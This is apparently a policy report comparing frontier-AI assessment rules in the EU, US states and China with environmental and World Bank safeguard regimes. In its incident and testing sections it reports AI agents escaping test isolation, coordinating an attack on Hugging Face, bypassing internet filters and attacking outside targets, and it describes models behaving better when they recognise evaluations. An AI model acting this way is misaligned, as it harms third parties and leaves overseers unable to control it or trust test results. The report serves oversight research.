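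The European Commission normally starts by requesting documents under Article 91 of the EU AI Act. If the documents don't show whether the developer has complied, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92. It may use independent experts and require access to the model, including its source code. Under Article 93, it can then request that the developer comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before making a request, it may discuss the problem with the developer and make any commitments the developer offers binding. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses a request.

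Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a developer for supplying false or incomplete information or for refusing access to a model. A developer can respond to the Commission's preliminary findings before being fined, and can then challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice. Anthropic had no comparable hearing before it had to shut off its models.

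The Commission does not appear to have fined a developer or restricted a model in the first months of these powers. It may have requested information without announcing it. These powers are slow to use. Because a Model Report can arrive on launch day, the Commission will usually be deciding whether to withdraw a model that people already use. If the model's parameters have been published, the Commission can't recall them.

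### What California can do about a false or missing report

Only California's attorney general can enforce the duties that SB 53 places on large developers. The attorney general can sue a developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, fails to report a serious incident or breaks its own framework. The penalty for each violation depends on its severity and can't exceed $1 million. A developer accused of making a false or misleading statement has a defence if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

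A company that risks a €600 million fine in Europe would pay at most $1 million in California for a false report. California's law doesn't let the attorney general block a release while a case continues. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but CSIS found no such provision in the newer state bills.

A false report is much harder for outsiders to detect than a missing one. California's SB 53 therefore protects employees who assess these risks if they report a danger or a violation to the attorney general. New York's law has no such protection, according to CSIS. California's attorney general does not appear to have brought a public case under SB 53 since it took effect in January 2026.

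### China's review before public launch

China has the strongest power to stop a launch. Its Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China if their service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, a category officials interpret broadly. Older rules on algorithms allow providers to file up to ten working days after launch, but regulators expect chatbot providers to complete the filing before launch. Regulators can test the service themselves and send it back for changes.

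The government has published many of the criteria. Under guidance from February 2024, which later became the basis for a national standard, a provider must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and test the model on at least 1,000 of them. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. The 5% limit prevents a provider from passing by making the model refuse almost everything.

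Most of these tests examine what a model says, including whether its output undermines state power or "core socialist values", and would reveal little about whether the model could escape its developer's control. The Measures exempt systems that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China. Chinese officials also have wide discretion to refuse a model that meets the published thresholds.

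The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, fears that the United States could go the same way. It argues that a government that can block a developer's revenue can extract concessions, which might begin with safety and later extend to what models are allowed to say.

### Two proposals for a more regular process

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that supervises stockbrokers under a federal agency. According to The Indian Express, the body would define which models count as frontier and test them for cyber, biological and other national security risks. It would also check whether they deceive people or try to get around safety measures. Independent experts would help design the tests and update them regularly.

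Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before launch. If this worked, the assessment could become a requirement for release in the United States. The proposal would cover more dangers than the executive order does, and a specialist body could probably hire technical staff more easily than a government department. But requiring a test doesn't determine what happens to a model that does badly. To block such a model, the body would need the authority to refuse its release, or a government agency would have to act on its findings.

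In the United Kingdom, the AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers, and it tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch. In *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called for developers to provide safety evidence before release and for a power to stop a release. These changes would replace voluntary access with something closer to the World Bank's approval stage. The committee can only recommend such a law, and the government would have to propose it.

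### Secret criteria or a fixed process

The White House declined to tell Axios why it was keeping its framework private, but there are obvious arguments for secrecy. Hostile governments would learn from a published cyber test which abilities American officials fear and how well those officials can measure them. Developers could train a model to score just below the threshold without making it much safer. New dangers also may not fit any existing criterion, and officials bound by a fixed procedure might lose days while attackers used the model.

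These are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, but weaker reasons to hide the rules of the process. The executive order classifies only the benchmarking and neither requires nor forbids publication of the framework. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, accepts that some technical detail should stay classified. She points out that the government has long published the thresholds in its export rules, such as the key length of encryption software, while keeping its assessment methods secret. An AI rule could similarly name the abilities that trigger a review without revealing how the NSA tests for them.

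Secrecy about the rules also favours the companies that have seen them. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) relays critics' fear that the government is quietly choosing who gets a head start. According to De Mooy, the government has published no criteria for choosing the roughly 100 organisations that have early access to restricted models.

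De Mooy's proposal would set a time limit on government review. If the government reached no decision in that time, the developer could release the model. To restrict the model for longer, officials would have to name their legal authority and give written reasons, and the developer could appeal to another part of government.

Release by default is the riskiest part of this proposal, because an understaffed agency could let a dangerous model through by running out of time. But the workload should be manageable. If five developers each submitted four models a year and every review took 30 days, the agency would be reviewing about 1.6 models at a time on average (20 × 30/365). The agency would need spare staff because several models might arrive in the same month. The clock should stop whenever a developer withholds access or information, and a short-term emergency power could deal with a danger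 that testers find on the last day.

The Atlantic Council's proposal covers models already on the market. Before suspending one, the government would have to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm and send it to Congress within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. The expiry date would not have affected the Fable 5 order, which the government lifted after 18 days. The written finding would have mattered more, because officials would have struggled to justify the order if the Amazon report showed only what weaker models could already do, and Congress would have seen any stronger evidence they had by 14 June.

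Anthropic itself supports a government power to block unsafe releases if a statute sets out a transparent and fair process. Such a process can still produce bad decisions, but people can identify the mistakes. The World Bank's Inspection Panel was able to find that staff had broken the Bank's rules in the Arun III project because the Bank had written those rules down. A reviewer of the Fable 5 order would have no comparable standard to apply.

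A fixed process with a narrow emergency power therefore seems safer than open-ended discretion, although the American experience so far is one shutdown and one delayed launch. The process would also have to protect the voluntary testing that already exists. The Atlantic Council wants the Commerce Department to restrict a model only with a written finding from CAISI, but it warns that companies may stop sharing information with the agency if what they disclose can be used against them. It therefore recommends review thresholds that do not depend on what companies volunteer. A legal duty to provide access would reduce the problem further, since a developer could no longer avoid scrutiny by opting out of testing.

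## Whether required assessments change outcomes

A required assessment can succeed if the builder or developer changes the design, an authority delays or refuses approval, or the finished project does less harm than it otherwise would have. Researchers can find design changes and refusals in the records, but avoided harm is much harder to measure because they would have to know what would have happened without the assessment. The Gujarat researchers could compare two audit systems because they randomly assigned factories to each, but governments don't exempt dams from assessment at random.

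Comparing assessed projects with unassessed ones doesn't reliably show whether assessments reduce harm. Governments reserve full assessments for the most dangerous projects, so assessed projects may do more harm on average even if every assessment reduced the harm. An assessment rule can also deter a company from proposing a bad project, which leaves no record to study.

The measured effect of assessments also depends on which evidence researchers use. *The interminable issue of effectiveness* (Cashmore, Gwilliam and colleagues, 2004) describes a Dutch government study of ten environmental assessments. Project documents showed that the assessment had affected the approval decision in 20% of cases. When the researchers reconstructed what had happened, the figure rose to 40%, and the people involved reported an effect in 60%.

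### How often environmental assessment alters a project

Cashmore and colleagues reviewed a dozen studies, mostly British and Dutch. Several of the British studies found that developers had modified about half to two-thirds of projects, but often in minor ways. In one small survey from 1993, 47% of respondents reported minor changes and 11% major ones. Assessments usually led to design changes and measures to reduce harm, and seldom to a different location.

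Wood and Jones (1997) studied 40 British planning decisions and found that required assessments rarely changed whether a project was approved. In only one case, the planning officer thought the decision would have gone the other way without an assessment. Officers said the assessment made no difference in 47% of cases. In the remaining half, the decision stayed the same but the assessment helped in other ways, such as by supplying information that officers used to set permit conditions.

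Most of this evidence comes from asking people in the field, who may exaggerate the value of their work. Wood and Jones found that even when officials said an assessment had real influence on a project, their written reports on the project didn't show that influence.

Later evidence is similar. The Office for Environmental Protection's *Environmental Impact Assessment (EIA)* cites a 2016 survey in which 13% of respondents thought assessment had led to extensive changes in project planning, while 42% thought it had mainly led to limited ones. About 2% saw no effect, and just over 4% thought it had led to the best environmental option. In *Influence of EIA on project planning and design*, Gronow (2022) calls the record "variable and somewhat disappointing".

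If AI assessments work in the same way, they will mostly produce better filters and tighter limits on access, and few cancelled releases.

### How long assessments take

Full environmental impact statements that US agencies completed in 2024 took a median of 2.2 years from public notice to final statement, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025). That was 28% less than the 2020 median, which implies a 2020 median of about three years. The White House's *New Data Shows Biden-Harris Administration Improved Speed of Federal Permitting* (2025) notes that full statements make up only about 1% of reviews under the National Environmental Policy Act.

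These figures measure how long the statements took, not how long they delayed the projects. A builder may spend the same two years raising money or buying land. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, argues that environmental reviews are rarely the main cause of delay.

A two-year review would outlast the commercial life of many AI models. The EU's Code of Practice suggests 20 business days for most tests, which would delay a developer far less but leave much less time to find a problem.

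### What the World Bank's evaluators found

The World Bank's *Safeguards and Sustainability Policies in a Changing World* (2010) was the first evaluation of the Bank's full set of safeguards. The Bank's Independent Evaluation Group examined projects approved in fiscal years 1999 to 2008 by reviewing project files, visiting sites, surveying staff and campaign groups, and interviewing borrowers. The group estimated that projects under way at any one time were displacing more than a million people or affecting their livelihoods. It concluded that the safeguards had helped to avoid or reduce large-scale harm.

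The evidence for this conclusion was incomplete. The evaluators could confirm for only two-thirds of the projects they sampled that borrowers had reduced harm. For the rest, the files often contained too little information to tell. Completion reports for a fifth of Category A projects, the riskiest group, and for half of Category B projects lacked information on how the safeguards had performed.

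The Bank did much better before approval than after it. More than 90% of the assessments and plans in the sample were satisfactory, but more than a third of projects had inadequate environmental and social supervision. Category A projects did better, with four-fifths well supervised.

Screening was also unreliable. The evaluators rated the risks of 97 completed projects and compared their ratings with the categories that Bank staff had chosen. Of the 28 projects with the highest risks, staff had put eight in Category B, where they received less scrutiny. Staff had also placed 12% to 16% of the 97 projects in too high a category.

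In the 53 projects with usable data, borrowers spent an estimated median of almost $6 million on safeguards, about 5% of the Bank's loan and 3% of the project's total cost. The Bank's own median recorded cost was below $40,000, although its accounts left out the cost of some staff and consultants.

Some borrowers avoided the rules. In a survey, 38% of the Bank's project leaders said that a client had avoided a project or dropped part of one because of the safeguards. One African government dropped a plan to improve water and sanitation in poor districts because it could not agree with the Bank on how to treat squatters, so the squatters didn't get the improvements. But 15% of the managers interviewed had clients who sought out the Bank because its approval helped them raise money elsewhere.

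**Benefits.** The Bank had no systematic data on benefits, so the evaluators gave each project a score:

benefit score = degree of mitigation × (social risk + environmental risk)

The degree of mitigation ran from 0.25 for unsatisfactory work to 1 for excellent work. Dangerous projects therefore scored highest when their borrowers managed the dangers well. The score can be used to rank projects, but not to tell whether the benefits exceeded the costs in dollars. It also counts every successful measure as a benefit of the safeguards, including any that national law would have required anyway.

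The evaluators then estimated dollar values for two hypothetical Bank projects.

| **Hypothetical project** | **Safeguards** | **Cost** | **Benefit** | **Benefit per dollar of cost** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **African road through rainforest** | Environmental | $9 million | $330 million | About $37 |
| | Social | $3.2 million | $2.6–4.3 million | $0.80–1.30 |
| **Asian water and sanitation** | Environmental | $0.75 million | Up to $20 million | Above $1 if safeguards produced at least 13% of the health and tourism benefits |
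| | Social | $13.3 million | $14.9–47.2 million | $1.10–3.50 |

The $37 figure depends heavily on the value of the forest and the weight given to future benefits. The evaluators discounted the road's benefits at 5% a year and the water project's at 12%. A benefit worth $1 million in 30 years is worth about $231,000 today at 5%, but only about $33,000 at 12%. They had a reason for the lower rate, since a forest provides benefits for a very long time. Still, the table gives an estimate of what safeguards could achieve under favourable assumptions, not a measurement of their results.

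### What Inspection Panel cases add

By the time of the 2010 evaluation, the Panel had received 64 requests containing 307 complaints and had found 110 breaches of Bank policy. Of these, 63 concerned the safeguards, and the policy on environmental assessment accounted for 21, more than any other. Most of the safeguard breaches began with poor assessment or consultation during design that nobody later corrected. Problems that arose during construction caused about a fifth.

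*Lessons from the World Bank Inspection Panel on environmental assessment* (Castro de la Mata and Barlas, 2017) reports that 29 of the 34 cases the Panel had investigated by 2017 involved environmental assessment. Nine of the investigated projects were in Category B, which supports the evaluators' doubts about screening. Assessments often covered the natural environment but overlooked changes in how people used land or earned a living.

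Castro de la Mata and Barlas, who both worked for the Panel, warn that its cases don't represent the Bank's whole portfolio. People complain about projects that have gone wrong, so the cases can't show how often assessments fail. But the Bank sometimes learned from failures. After the Panel investigated a transport project in Uganda, for example, the Bank issued guidance on the risks of bringing in outside workers and set up a task force on gender-based violence.

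A full investigation cost the Bank more than $500,000 in staff time, though the cost of all complaints averaged only about $9,000 per project across the Bank's portfolio. One manager told the evaluators that the Panel had produced "a culture of fear and paralysis at the Bank".

### Canada's questionnaire

Research on Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment has looked mainly at the form and how people respond to it. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, Johnson and Heidari (2023) asked 38 university students to play the roles of scientists, product managers and users at a company with a new video chatbot. Each team spent one 80-minute class completing a questionnaire from the Canadian government, a US government body or Microsoft.

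Half the students changed their minds about which concern was most urgent. Average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 on a five-point scale. The questions on the forms also affected which dangers students noticed. Only students with the Microsoft form, which asked about stereotyping, listed it as a new concern, and several with the American form, which asked about children, began to worry about them.

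The study was small, and the researchers ran no significance tests. Every team that discussed the product used a form, so the discussion itself may have caused some of the changes. The participants were students with no product to sell.

Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert (2023) are more critical in *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems*. They examined a completed Canadian assessment of a tool that reads employee reviews and found little in it about why the tool might go wrong. They argue that the questionnaire may work mainly as a "bureaucratic rubber stamp". Neither paper tested whether the questionnaire led Canadian departments to build safer systems or treat people more fairly.

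### The release that OpenAI cancelled

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model had sometimes gone beyond what it was authorised to do in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Supporters of assessment hope that companies that find such problems will hold a product back, even when it is valuable and close to launch.

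OpenAI's decision is weaker evidence for mandatory assessment, because the company might have made the same decision without any assessment law. It ran the tests itself and was already under pressure after several accidents, and in June the federal government had shown that it could take a rival's models off the market. But California's law would have made the results harder to ignore, since OpenAI would have had to publish a summary of its risk assessment at launch and follow its own framework.

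OpenAI released the earlier GPT-6 Astra with restrictions on its cyber abilities, a more typical outcome, much as a planning authority approves a project with conditions. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of runs in a simulated environment, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task by tampering with software they relied on. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did this in 6.3% of runs. These figures come from The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The release began on 3 September, 25 days before the institute's findings became public.

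### Accidents before release

An assessment due at launch can't prevent harm a model causes earlier, during training or testing. Several models caused such harm in 2026.

The most serious known case was the attack on Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI was running about 1,200 AI agents in a test of their cyber abilities and had meant to keep them isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI established only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

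Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests that staff had set up incorrectly. The tests dated back to April. One model, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got around a filter on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and paused other training and testing that gave its most capable models access to tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

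The quarterly summaries of internal use that the state laws require come too late to stop a three-day attack. The EU's duty to assess risks during development suits such cases better, but only if the developer checks its test environment before the test begins.

In the July cases, the tests themselves caused the harm. A model with good tools and few safeguards is a capable attacker, and any gap in the test environment gives it a way out. Better assessments may therefore need containment rules, including an outside check of the environment and someone who watches the test and can shut it down.

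### Models that recognise a test

A test predicts how a model will behave after release only if the model behaves similarly in both settings. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured whether models can distinguish tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from both. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The human comparison group scored 0.92.

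Recognising a test can change how a model behaves. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) examined whether OpenAI models would secretly break rules or deliberately do badly on tests, and found causal evidence that they did so less often when they were aware of being evaluated. Both studies predate the models now on the market, which may be better at spotting a test.

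A simple calculation shows how much a test could miss. Suppose a model breaks an important rule in 10% of real tasks. If it never recognises a test, 50 test runs have a 99.5% chance of revealing at least one violation:

1 − 0.90^50 ≈ 99.5%

Now suppose it recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. The rate of violations that testers see falls to 2%, and the chance of finding any falls with it:

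1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%

Testers who found one violation in 50 runs would estimate a rate of 2%, even if the rate in real use was 10%. More runs would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error. Developers can reduce the problem by making tests more realistic, reading the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, and monitoring its behavior in real use.

Models don't always behave well when they recognise a test. METR found that the agents' attack on Hugging Face seemed to be aimed mainly at learning how the test's scoring system worked. The agents had apparently detected that they were being scored, which gave them a reason to break in.

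### New tools and longer runs

A model's abilities also depend on its harness, the software around it that gives it tools, stores its notes and controls what information it sees at each step. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports two scores from the same day on a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's features for managing long sessions.

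The same model would therefore have scored both above and below a danger threshold of 80% on a similar test. Customers and outside programmers can also build a better harness months after release. In the EU, the developer might then have to update its Model Report, but a new harness alone may not require a new transparency report in the states.

Long tasks pose a similar problem. METR measures the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), it put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

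Rare failures become likely when many agents run for a long time. Suppose an agent leaves its permitted scope once in every 1,000 hours on average. A developer that runs 100 one-hour tests has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures. If the developer then runs 1,200 agents for a day, it should expect about 29 failures in 28,800 hours of work. This calculation treats the agents as independent, but the agents in July shared information and worked together, which no test of a single agent could have revealed.

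### Paperwork or a source of power

Critics say that impact assessment turns into paperwork, and there are good reasons in past experience to think so. Mehta and colleagues argue that officials have used environmental statements to justify the effects of projects rather than to hold anyone accountable for them. They also cite two researchers who found a Chinese filing on Weibo's "hot search" algorithm so general that someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could have guessed the filing's contents. The World Bank's evaluators found that staff enforced procedures but did not persuade borrowers to care about the results.

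Defenders reply that even a weak assessment leaves a record that others can use later. The World Bank's Inspection Panel could trace many harms to poor assessments because the Bank had kept the documents. Such a record is useful only if it contains a claim that could prove false. After an accident, an investigator can check a developer's claim that its agents leave their permitted scope in fewer than one run in 1,000, but cannot check a rating of "moderate".

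Assessment rules also create jobs inside an organisation for people who look for harm. Their influence depends partly on who controls their budget. At the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank Group's lender to private companies, central funds paid for environmental and social supervision. For most Category B projects at the Bank itself, the units running the projects decided whether to pay for it. Evaluators found inadequate supervision in more than a quarter of the corporation's projects and more than a third of the Bank's. The two lenders have different clients, so funding may not explain the whole gap, but the evaluators blamed the Bank's arrangement for much of its poor supervision. A safety team at an AI company would be similarly weak if it needed the product team's money to run a test.

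Finally, a written assessment can give outsiders grounds to sue. The Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* describes federal courts as "instrumental in guiding agency compliance" with the Act over five decades. An agency that expects a lawsuit has an incentive to take its impact statement seriously, although the Supreme Court's 2025 railway decision weakened that incentive. The state AI laws similarly let an attorney general sue a large developer that breaks its own framework.

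The threat of a lawsuit can also discourage a company from looking for danger. A developer that finds a serious problem and releases the model anyway has created evidence against itself, which it could have avoided by running only easy tests. The EU's Code makes this harder by setting standards for the tests. The state laws set no such standards, so the criticism that assessments are only paperwork is more likely to be true of them.

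## How assessment rules spread to other bodies

The World Bank wrote its safeguards for its own loans, but other lenders soon adopted similar rules. Some borrowing governments also passed laws that resembled the Bank's policies. Dann and Riegner note that in 2010 the Bank's evaluators said the safeguards had benefited the Bank mainly by making it a recognized leader in environmental and social standards. The rules on frontier AI spread faster, from a presidential order to the EU and three US states in less than three years.

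### From the World Bank to other lenders

The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank Group's lender to private companies, adopted its own Performance Standards in place of the Bank's safeguards in 2006 and revised them in 2012. The eight standards cover risk assessment, labour, pollution, community safety, land acquisition, biodiversity, indigenous peoples and cultural heritage. The Bank's own rules did not cover labour until 2018.

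In 2003 ten private banks launched the Equator Principles, a voluntary agreement that now largely follows the IFC's standards. Member banks agree to assess the environmental and social risks of large projects, including any that cost at least $10 million and are funded by a project loan. They must refuse finance to clients that will not or cannot comply. The agreement had 126 members in June 2026, according to *Tracking the Equator Principles* (2026), a page by BankTrack, which monitors banks. The Equator Principles' *Signatories & EPFI Reporting* gives the same number.

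Export credit agencies, the government bodies that insure or finance a country's exports, have similar rules. Members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have shared a recommendation on the environmental review of these exports since 2003, and it now includes social assessments like the World Bank's. Some agencies have also signed the Equator Principles, including France's Bpifrance Assurance Export in April 2025 and Sweden's EKN in September 2026 (Equator Principles, 2026).

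The Asian, African and Inter-American development banks and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development based their standards on the World Bank's and created complaints bodies like the World Bank's Inspection Panel. The Asian Development Bank combined its policies in a single statement in 2009, which it replaced with a new framework in January 2026. The African Development Bank adopted its Integrated Safeguards System in 2013, and an updated version took effect in 2024. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), which China proposed in 2013, opened in 2016 with its own framework.

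### Why lenders and governments adopted the rules

Governments sometimes imitate a rule they have resisted. India opposed the World Bank's resettlement standards for decades, especially the compensation of squatters. But in 2013 it passed a land acquisition law that strongly resembles the Bank's 2001 resettlement policy in its structure and its provisions on social impact assessment. The Bank had no prominent part in drafting the law, but Dann and Riegner think it plausible that India drew on its experience with Bank projects.

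The Bank can't take credit for every similar law. India's Environment Protection Act, the legal basis for the country's environmental assessments, dates from 1986, three years before the Bank's first directive on environmental assessment. The Bank could have influenced only the 1994 notification that put assessments into practice. Dann and Riegner acknowledge that nobody has systematically studied how far the Bank changed its borrowers' laws.

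Joint financing gives lenders a more practical reason to share rules, because a borrower can't easily follow two different resettlement plans when two banks pay for the same road. PRIF, which coordinates infrastructure donors in the Pacific islands, compares the rules of eight partners in a table called *Comparison of E&S Safeguard Policies among the Development Partners*, to help them negotiate a "Shared Approach" to future projects. The table uses the World Bank's standards as the benchmark. Australia already applies those standards, or the IFC's, to large or complex projects, and Japan endorses them to fill gaps in its own.

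The AIIB also relied mostly on other lenders' rules at first. Three of its first four projects used the rules of a bank that was helping to finance them, and the fourth, in Bangladesh, used the AIIB's own, according to *A legal study of the AIIB’s new Environmental and Social Framework* (2022).

Shareholders later pressed the AIIB to improve its rules. *The Beijing-led Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank* (Horta and Wang, 2022), a critical study for Germany's Heinrich Böll Foundation, describes a dispute over deadlines for publishing assessments. The AIIB's first framework required only "timely" publication. Germany, the largest shareholder from outside the region, called for clear deadlines in 2017, and the AIIB added them in 2021. Draft assessments must now be public 60 days before approval for the riskiest projects and 30 days for Category B projects. Management can set a different period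 in exceptional circumstances, or defer publication if the information is commercially sensitive.

Bond buyers have a less direct influence. Horta and Wang argue that European membership was essential to the AIIB's top credit rating, which lets it raise more money on the bond market. They add that few people would have taken the bank's environmental claims seriously based on the records of its three largest shareholders, China, India and Russia. ISS ESG, an agency that investors pay to rate lenders' environmental and social performance, gave the AIIB a C+ in 2022, and only three of the 32 comparable institutions scored higher. Neither study shows that bond buyers made the AIIB change a particular rule.

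The Pelosi amendment is a clearer case of a condition attached to money. The Asian and African banks also had to meet its 120-day deadline if they wanted American votes. The World Bank, which has signed loan agreements with 146 countries, passed its own conditions on to borrowers. A government whose laws fell short of the safeguards had to meet the higher standard for the project in question or give up the loan, but it could leave its national law unchanged.

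Staff can also take rules from one employer to another. According to the legal study, the AIIB presumably based its first framework on the World Bank's, with help from Stephen Lintner, a former senior expert there. The AIIB recruited many other staff from existing development banks. Horta and Wang write that the AIIB's founding articles and several of its policies mirror those of other banks in an "almost cut and paste fashion".

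### Members that sign but do little

A bank can sign the Equator Principles and face little outside scrutiny. In 2020 BankTrack examined 37 projects that member banks had financed in high-risk sectors such as oil, mining and hydropower. The Principles call for consultation with local people and a way for them to complain. BankTrack found no evidence of one or both in 24 of the projects, including 16 where it found no evidence of either.

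BankTrack campaigns against many such projects, and a lack of public evidence doesn't prove that nobody consulted the residents. But the Principles make this hard to check. Member banks are supposed to publish the names of projects they finance, but they can omit any project whose client objects. There is also no central body to investigate complaints that a bank has broken the Principles. The association said in 2019 that it would consider creating one, but its chair has since ruled it out.

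The Principles also require less in rich countries, where member banks rely mainly on local law. A country qualifies if it belongs to the OECD and the World Bank classes it as high-income. According to the Equator Principles association, banks make no independent assessment of how well each country protects people and the environment. The United States qualifies, and Equator banks financed the Dakota Access oil pipeline there over the objections of indigenous groups. The campaign that followed helped prompt a revision of the Principles but did not achieve its aim of ending members' finance for new fossil fuel projects.

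A bank that finds the Principles inconvenient can leave. Membership fell from 138 to 126 after departures mainly by US banks in 2024. Nordea, a large Nordic bank, left in April 2026 but says it still considers environmental and social criteria in project finance, according to Net Zero Investor's *Nordea exits environmental project finance network*. Unlike these banks, a World Bank borrower can't abandon its duties mid-project without breaking its loan agreement.

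### The AIIB's wording and practice

The AIIB's framework lists activities that it will not "knowingly" finance, including those that use forced labour. The IFC's equivalent list omits the word "knowingly". The two lenders might still approve the same projects, because neither can refuse a project over something it has no way of knowing. The difference would matter if someone later discovered forced labour at one of these projects. An IFC loan would break the IFC's rule, whereas the AIIB could say that it had not known, and a lender can say this more often if it investigates less.

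The two banks also differ on indigenous peoples. The World Bank's current framework requires their free, prior and informed consent in certain cases, such as when a project would move them from their land. The AIIB requires free, prior and informed *consultation*, a term from the World Bank's earlier policy. *A legal study of the AIIB's new Environmental and Social Framework* expects the two requirements to have much the same effect, because even the World Bank can find that a community has consented when some members object. The AIIB's first president, Jin Liqun, said more bluntly in 2016 that if 99% of households accepted the compensation, the other 1% would have to take the money and move.

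The AIIB's wording sounds stricter than the World Bank's on one point. Both banks sometimes let a borrower follow its own rules instead of the bank's. The World Bank asks whether those rules are "likely to address" the project's risks, while the AIIB asks whether they are "adequate". According to the legal study, nobody yet knows whether the difference in wording matters in practice.

The AIIB's complaints body is harder to use than the World Bank's. Complainants must normally try the project's own complaints process and then the AIIB's management first, while the World Bank requires only that they go to its management first. Just over half of the AIIB projects in the study (72 of 142) were outside the body's reach, largely because another lender's rules applied to them. People affected by those projects may be able to complain to the other lender instead. According to the study, the AIIB's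 body, which began work in 2019, had received no complaints.

Horta and Wang describe problems in projects that the AIIB handled itself. In 2017 it lent $250 million to Beijing Gas to replace coal with natural gas in 510 villages around the Chinese capital. European shareholders asked which villages the project would affect, and the AIIB refused to tell them because the borrower was a private company. More than a year later it released a partial list, which covered only villages where the work had already taken place.

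The second case is a tourism development at Mandalika, on the Indonesian island of Lombok. The AIIB and the Indonesian developer said almost 93% of the land was free of disputes. But two months before the AIIB approved the project, the provincial government had urged the developer to resolve land conflicts. The AIIB published the completed resettlement plan 15 months after approval. In 2021 UN human rights experts questioned whether the AIIB had investigated the project properly, and one of them later said the developer had forcibly evicted residents without proper consultation.

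Horta and Wang, who are critics of the AIIB, chose these cases, and World Bank projects have had similar failures. The World Bank's evaluators published evidence on how common such failures were, but the AIIB kept its own early assessment of the 2016 framework confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell whether Beijing Gas and Mandalika are typical.

### From a presidential order to state laws

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to tell the federal government how they protected those models and what their safety tests had found. They did not have to publish anything. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but by then its threshold had influenced other rules. According to CSIS, negotiators on the EU AI Act used it as a benchmark but set their own threshold ten times lower.

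In May 2024, leading AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. CSIS counts 20 signatories. Each promised to publish a safety framework, to define the level at which risks would be intolerable, and to withhold a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published such policies in 2023. CSIS thinks the companies probably negotiated the text with the organisers in the weeks before the summit.

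The EU's Code of Practice turned similar promises into detailed steps in July 2025. California's SB 53 made the framework a legal duty that September. New York followed in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026.

| | **Compute threshold** | **Safety framework** | **Harms** | **Can officials add a smaller model?** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Executive Order 14110** | 10^26 | Not required | Serious risks to security, the economy or public health | No, but the Commerce Department could change the technical test |
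| **Seoul commitments** | None | Published | Severe risks, with limits set by each company | No |
| **EU AI Act and Code** | 10^25 | Full text to the AI Office; public summary where necessary | Systemic risk, including manipulation and violations of rights | Yes |
| **California, New York and Illinois** | 10^26 | Published, with redactions | Catastrophic risk | No |

Requirements for safety frameworks and some form of disclosure spread widely. Large companies already had frameworks, so a law requiring one cost them little. The US states did not adopt the EU's power to designate smaller models or its broader definition of harm, which would have forced developers to run new kinds of tests. Cost and industry opposition probably explain much of this difference.

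In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked three models above 10^26 operations and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26, according to CSIS. On those figures, the EU threshold covers about six times as many models as the states' threshold. The true numbers are probably higher, because many developers no longer disclose their training compute.

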